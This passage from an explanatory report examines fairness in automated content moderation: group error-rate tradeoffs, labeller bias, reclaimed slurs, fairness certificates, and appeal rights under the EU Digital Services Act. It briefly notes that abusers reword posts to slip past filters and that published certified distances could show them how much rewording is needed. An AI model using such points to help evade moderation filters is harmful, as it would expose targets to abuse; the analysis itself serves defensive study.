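| Harmless posts removed | 10 of 750 (1.3%) | 2 of 902 (0.2%) |
| Abusive posts missed | 60 of 250 (24%) | 60 of 98 (61%) |

To raise group X's rate of missed abuse to group Y's, the platform would have to leave up about half of the 200 posts that are almost certainly abusive. To raise group Y's false-positive rate to group X's, it would have to remove about 25 posts that each have only a 60% chance of being abusive. Either change favours group X, which posts more abuse, and in effect treats abuse as less serious when that group posts it. Unusual score distributions can reverse this effect, but Bakalar and colleagues had not seen this in practice.

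Easy cases also distort error rates. If group X posted another 3,760 birthday greetings, its false-positive rate would fall to match group Y's, even though the platform treated every disputed post as before. Abusers could exploit the other error rate by adding 250 posts of blatant harassment. If the platform removed them all, group X's rate of missed abuse would halve to 12%. A platform committed to equal rates would then have to be more lenient with the group's remaining posts.

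These are good reasons not to calculate error rates over all posts, but weaker reasons to ignore error rates on a fixed set of difficult posts, such as harmless comments that mention a religion. Easy posts such as greetings can't be added to a fixed set to lower its error rate.

An equal threshold can still leave one group with most of the burden. A harmless post from group X is six times as likely to be removed as one from group Y. On a platform, equalising error rates would move some harm from authors to readers, or the reverse, and a person could reasonably prefer that. Bakalar and colleagues defend unequal error rates with a medical example in which doctors treat everyone whose chance of cancer is above 20%. This rule misses 43% of cancers in men and 22% in women, but changing it to equalise those rates would make at least one sex worse off and help neither. The example differs from moderation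 because the same patient bears the harm of both unnecessary treatment and a missed cancer. Bakalar and colleagues accept that a platform has to choose whose harm to prioritise.

A poor classifier can also pass their test. Suppose 92 of 100 posts in a dialect are abusive, and the classifier can't distinguish them from the other eight, so it gives every post a score of 0.92. It is calibrated and uses the right threshold, but it removes all eight harmless posts, which a better model might have kept. An auditor therefore also needs to compare how well the scores separate abusive posts from harmless ones in each group.

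#### Biased labels

Many models' scores are not true probabilities, so Bakalar and colleagues find the threshold a model really applies by estimating what share of posts right at the cutoff are abusive. If the share is 91% for one group and 75% for another, the cutoff implies that a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as missed abuse in the first group but only three times as bad in the second.

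This estimate is accurate only if the labels are. Suppose labellers call 91 of 100 borderline posts in African American English abusive, but people who know the dialect agree about only 70. The threshold would appear to be 0.91, as the platform intended, but would actually be 0.70. At 0.70, the platform is treating a wrongful removal as about 2.3 times as bad as missed abuse, instead of ten times as bad.

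To catch such bias, Bakalar and colleagues have an expert in the policy check a sample of posts. They then infer the labellers' own threshold with signal detection theory, a model from psychology. It assumes that a labeller weighs the evidence that a post is abusive and flags the post if the evidence is strong enough. The strength of the evidence follows one normal distribution for harmless posts and another, equally wide but with a higher average, for abusive ones. If a share $\phi$ of the posts is abusive, the labellers' false-positive and false-negative rates (FPR and FNR) give

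$$z = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}), \qquad d = z - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR}), \qquad c = \frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,e^{-zd + d^2/2}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Take two groups in which half the sampled posts are abusive. If labellers wrongly flag 10% of harmless posts and miss 10% of abuse in the first group, $c$ is 1, and they flag a post once it is 50% likely to be abusive. If the rates are 20% and 5% in the second group, $c$ is about 2.7, and they flag a post at only 27%.

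The model works poorly when some posts are obvious and others are truly ambiguous. If labellers make more mistakes about one group, it also can't show whether that group's posts are harder to judge or the labellers rush through them. More importantly, the expert applies the written policy, so if the policy counts every use of a slur as abuse, the expert and the labellers will agree on removing affectionate uses, and the check will find no bias. Bakalar and colleagues would send that problem to the people who write the policy. It is sensible to separate the policy from its implementation, but a platform with an unfair policy could still pass every test of implementation.

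#### Errors that cost groups differently

The case for equal thresholds assumes equal harms, and Bakalar and colleagues accept different thresholds when the harms differ. Suppose $c$ starts at 0.1, and missed abuse does five times as much harm when it targets a vulnerable minority. Then $c$ rises to 0.5 for posts about that minority, and the threshold falls to 0.67. If wrongful removal instead does twice as much harm to users from that minority, $c$ falls to 0.05 and the threshold for their posts rises to 0.95. When a member of the minority uses a slur for their own group, both adjustments apply, and the threshold is 0.80.

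A removal also affects all readers at once. If 10% of a post's readers belong to the targeted group, with $c = 0.5$ for them and 0.1 for everyone else, the average $c$ is 0.14 and the threshold is 0.88, close to what the majority alone would choose. A platform can avoid this problem only if it filters each reader's feed separately instead of deleting posts.

A lender can estimate the cost of a default from its accounts, but nobody can look up how much harm an insult does, so the formula mainly helps by making the platform state its choice. Binns and colleagues suggest that a platform could inform this choice with evidence on whether people with under-represented views leave mainly because of excessive removals or because of comments they find offensive.

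### When ignoring identity is wrong

A lender can leave race out of a credit model and still have a usable model, though this doesn't guarantee fairness. A moderation system that ignores identity words, however, can't enforce some of its rules, because whether "They are vermin" is hateful depends on whether it refers to rats or an ethnic group. Masking group names would stop a classifier from flagging "I am a gay man", but it would also remove information the classifier needs to recognize an attack on gay men.

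Reclaimed slurs raise a different problem because the relevant identity may be the speaker's. Suppose 100 posts have identical wording, 60 by members of a community using the word affectionately and 40 by outsiders attacking that community. A system that sees only the text must give all 100 the same score. It can either remove the 60 affectionate posts or leave up the 40 attacks, and more training on the same kind of text won't help. Using the surrounding conversation might help, and would be less intrusive than guessing who belongs to the community.

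A better policy doesn't by itself stop moderation models from misjudging reclaimed slurs. LlamaGuard 3's policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of personal characteristics. Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed slurs fall outside this definition, yet the model often flagged them. An explicit exception for reclaimed use made ShieldGemma more lenient towards derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones.

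### What carries over from each technique

#### Threshold adjustment

The lending practice of setting a cutoff by weighing the consequences of errors also suits moderation. Separate cutoffs for each group of users are harder to apply, because platforms may ask for age and gender but rarely know a person's race, religion or sexual orientation. Platforms can more easily group posts by whom they mention, but separate cutoffs for those groups hardly helped in Surana's tests. No cutoff can separate a harmless post from an abusive one with the same score.

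Bakalar and colleagues are also sceptical of fairness penalties in training. They argue that these penalties necessarily make a model less accurate and can hide the real cause of a gap, such as too little training data. Experiments with dialects support the second claim, since adding a few dialect examples nearly removed one filter's gap. The claim about accuracy is too strong, because Surana's robust training improved the ranking of comments about some groups, though it made calibration worse.

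#### Embedding debiasing

Adding harmless examples that mention neglected groups works in moderation because it weakens a false association while keeping the identity word available to the model. Removing identity from the vectors is much riskier. LEACE guarantees that any linear score has the same average in both groups. If 10% of posts that name a group are abusive, compared with 2% of other posts, a score with equal averages can't be calibrated for both. The method would in effect impose nearly equal removal rates, which make little sense for abuse.

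#### Group certificates

The sampling mathematics applies to posts as well as to loans. With Hoeffding's inequality, a platform needs about 30,000 harmless posts from each group to bound a gap in false-positive rates to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The labels are a bigger obstacle than the sample size. In the example above, the classifier wrongly removes ten harmless posts from group X. If labellers also mark those ten posts as harmful, the measured false-positive rate for group X is zero, and a certificate based on it would be wrong.

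Certificates that cover the inputs, such as FARE's, fit moderation poorly. They limit how much a later classifier can learn about the group, but in moderation the words that reveal a group may be the ones the rule is about. Any certificate based on past posts also goes out of date quickly, because slang changes and abusers choose their wording to get past the filter. A platform could certify its performance on last month's posts, but would have to renew the certificate often.

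#### Individual certificates

When two posts differ only by a simple swap of one identity word for another, it is reasonable to require the same verdict, since crowdworkers nearly always wanted a moderator to treat such pairs alike. For harder cases, the platform has to base its definition of similarity on its policy. If the policy protects religious groups but not hobbies, "I hate Muslims" and "I hate golfers" should get different verdicts. The definition also has to include context. If it covers only the text, two posts with identical wording are at distance zero, and the certificate would require the same verdict for an affectionate use of a slur and an attack.

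Filters for AI-generated images need another change, because a prompt has no single correct result. In *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023), Hao, Kumar and colleagues therefore compare rates of harmful results. If "female CEO" produces sexually explicit images 5% of the time and "male CEO" 2% of the time, the gap is three percentage points, and a developer can set a limit on it. A filter that blocked every image would have no gap, so the researchers separately compare how often prompts fail when the prompts mention a group and when they don't.

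#### Proofs about secret models

Platforms have a better reason than lenders to keep a model secret, because abusers who can study it can find wording it misses. A cryptographic commitment could show that a platform ran the same classifier, with the same cutoff, on everyone's posts, but it wouldn't cover decisions made by human moderators. The platform would also need a new commitment whenever it retrained the model or edited the policy in its prompt.

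Proofs of equal error rates also depend on labels. A lender that wants to prove equalized odds can wait for its approved borrowers to repay or default, while a platform has to pay people for judgements that others may dispute. The proof would show only that the platform calculated its error rates correctly from those labels. Some proofs may also help abusers. FairProof gives each person a distance within which the decision stays the same, and for a text classifier this would give abusers a rough idea of how much to reword a banned post.

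### Reasons and appeals

A refused borrower in the US is entitled to reasons. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the main reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

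The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons in the notice to be factors the lender actually scored. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. It doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". The notice may help someone correct an error or apply again, but this part of the regulation doesn't give them a right to appeal.

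EU users have more ways to challenge a moderation decision. The Council of the EU's published text of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform to give reasons when it removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account. The platform must identify the law or term it relied on and disclose any use of automated tools in the decision. Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, which gives targets of abuse a remedy. Small platforms are exempt from the complaint rules.

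The Act bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, but it requires only that qualified staff supervise the decisions. Verfassungsblog (2024) suggests that this could allow high-level supervision instead of a person reading each complaint. If so, a classifier's systematic errors could survive the appeal.

Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. Appeals therefore correct many mistakes, or at least reverse many decisions that platforms won't defend. The 30% is not the error rate for all decisions, because users choose which ones to appeal.

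Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, whose decision is not binding. These bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. Eleven bodies now operate. All are free to users, and the platform pays the fees whoever wins. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) argues that the fees reward the number of cases more than the quality of decisions. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which the European Commission commissioned from outside researchers, also identified problems with fees and with how platforms share information and carry out decisions.

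A right to complain helps little if people can't find the complaint form. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, Meta has four months from 30 November 2026 to make reporting and complaints easier on Facebook and Instagram. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

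Appeals can also widen a gap between groups. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts from each of two groups and corrects every mistake that someone appeals. If authors appeal 40% of the removals in one group and 10% in the other, 60 mistakes remain in the first and 90 in the second. The DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools, but its general reporting rule doesn't require separate rates for different groups. A platform could therefore publish its reports and answer every complaint without finding out whether its errors affect one group more than another.
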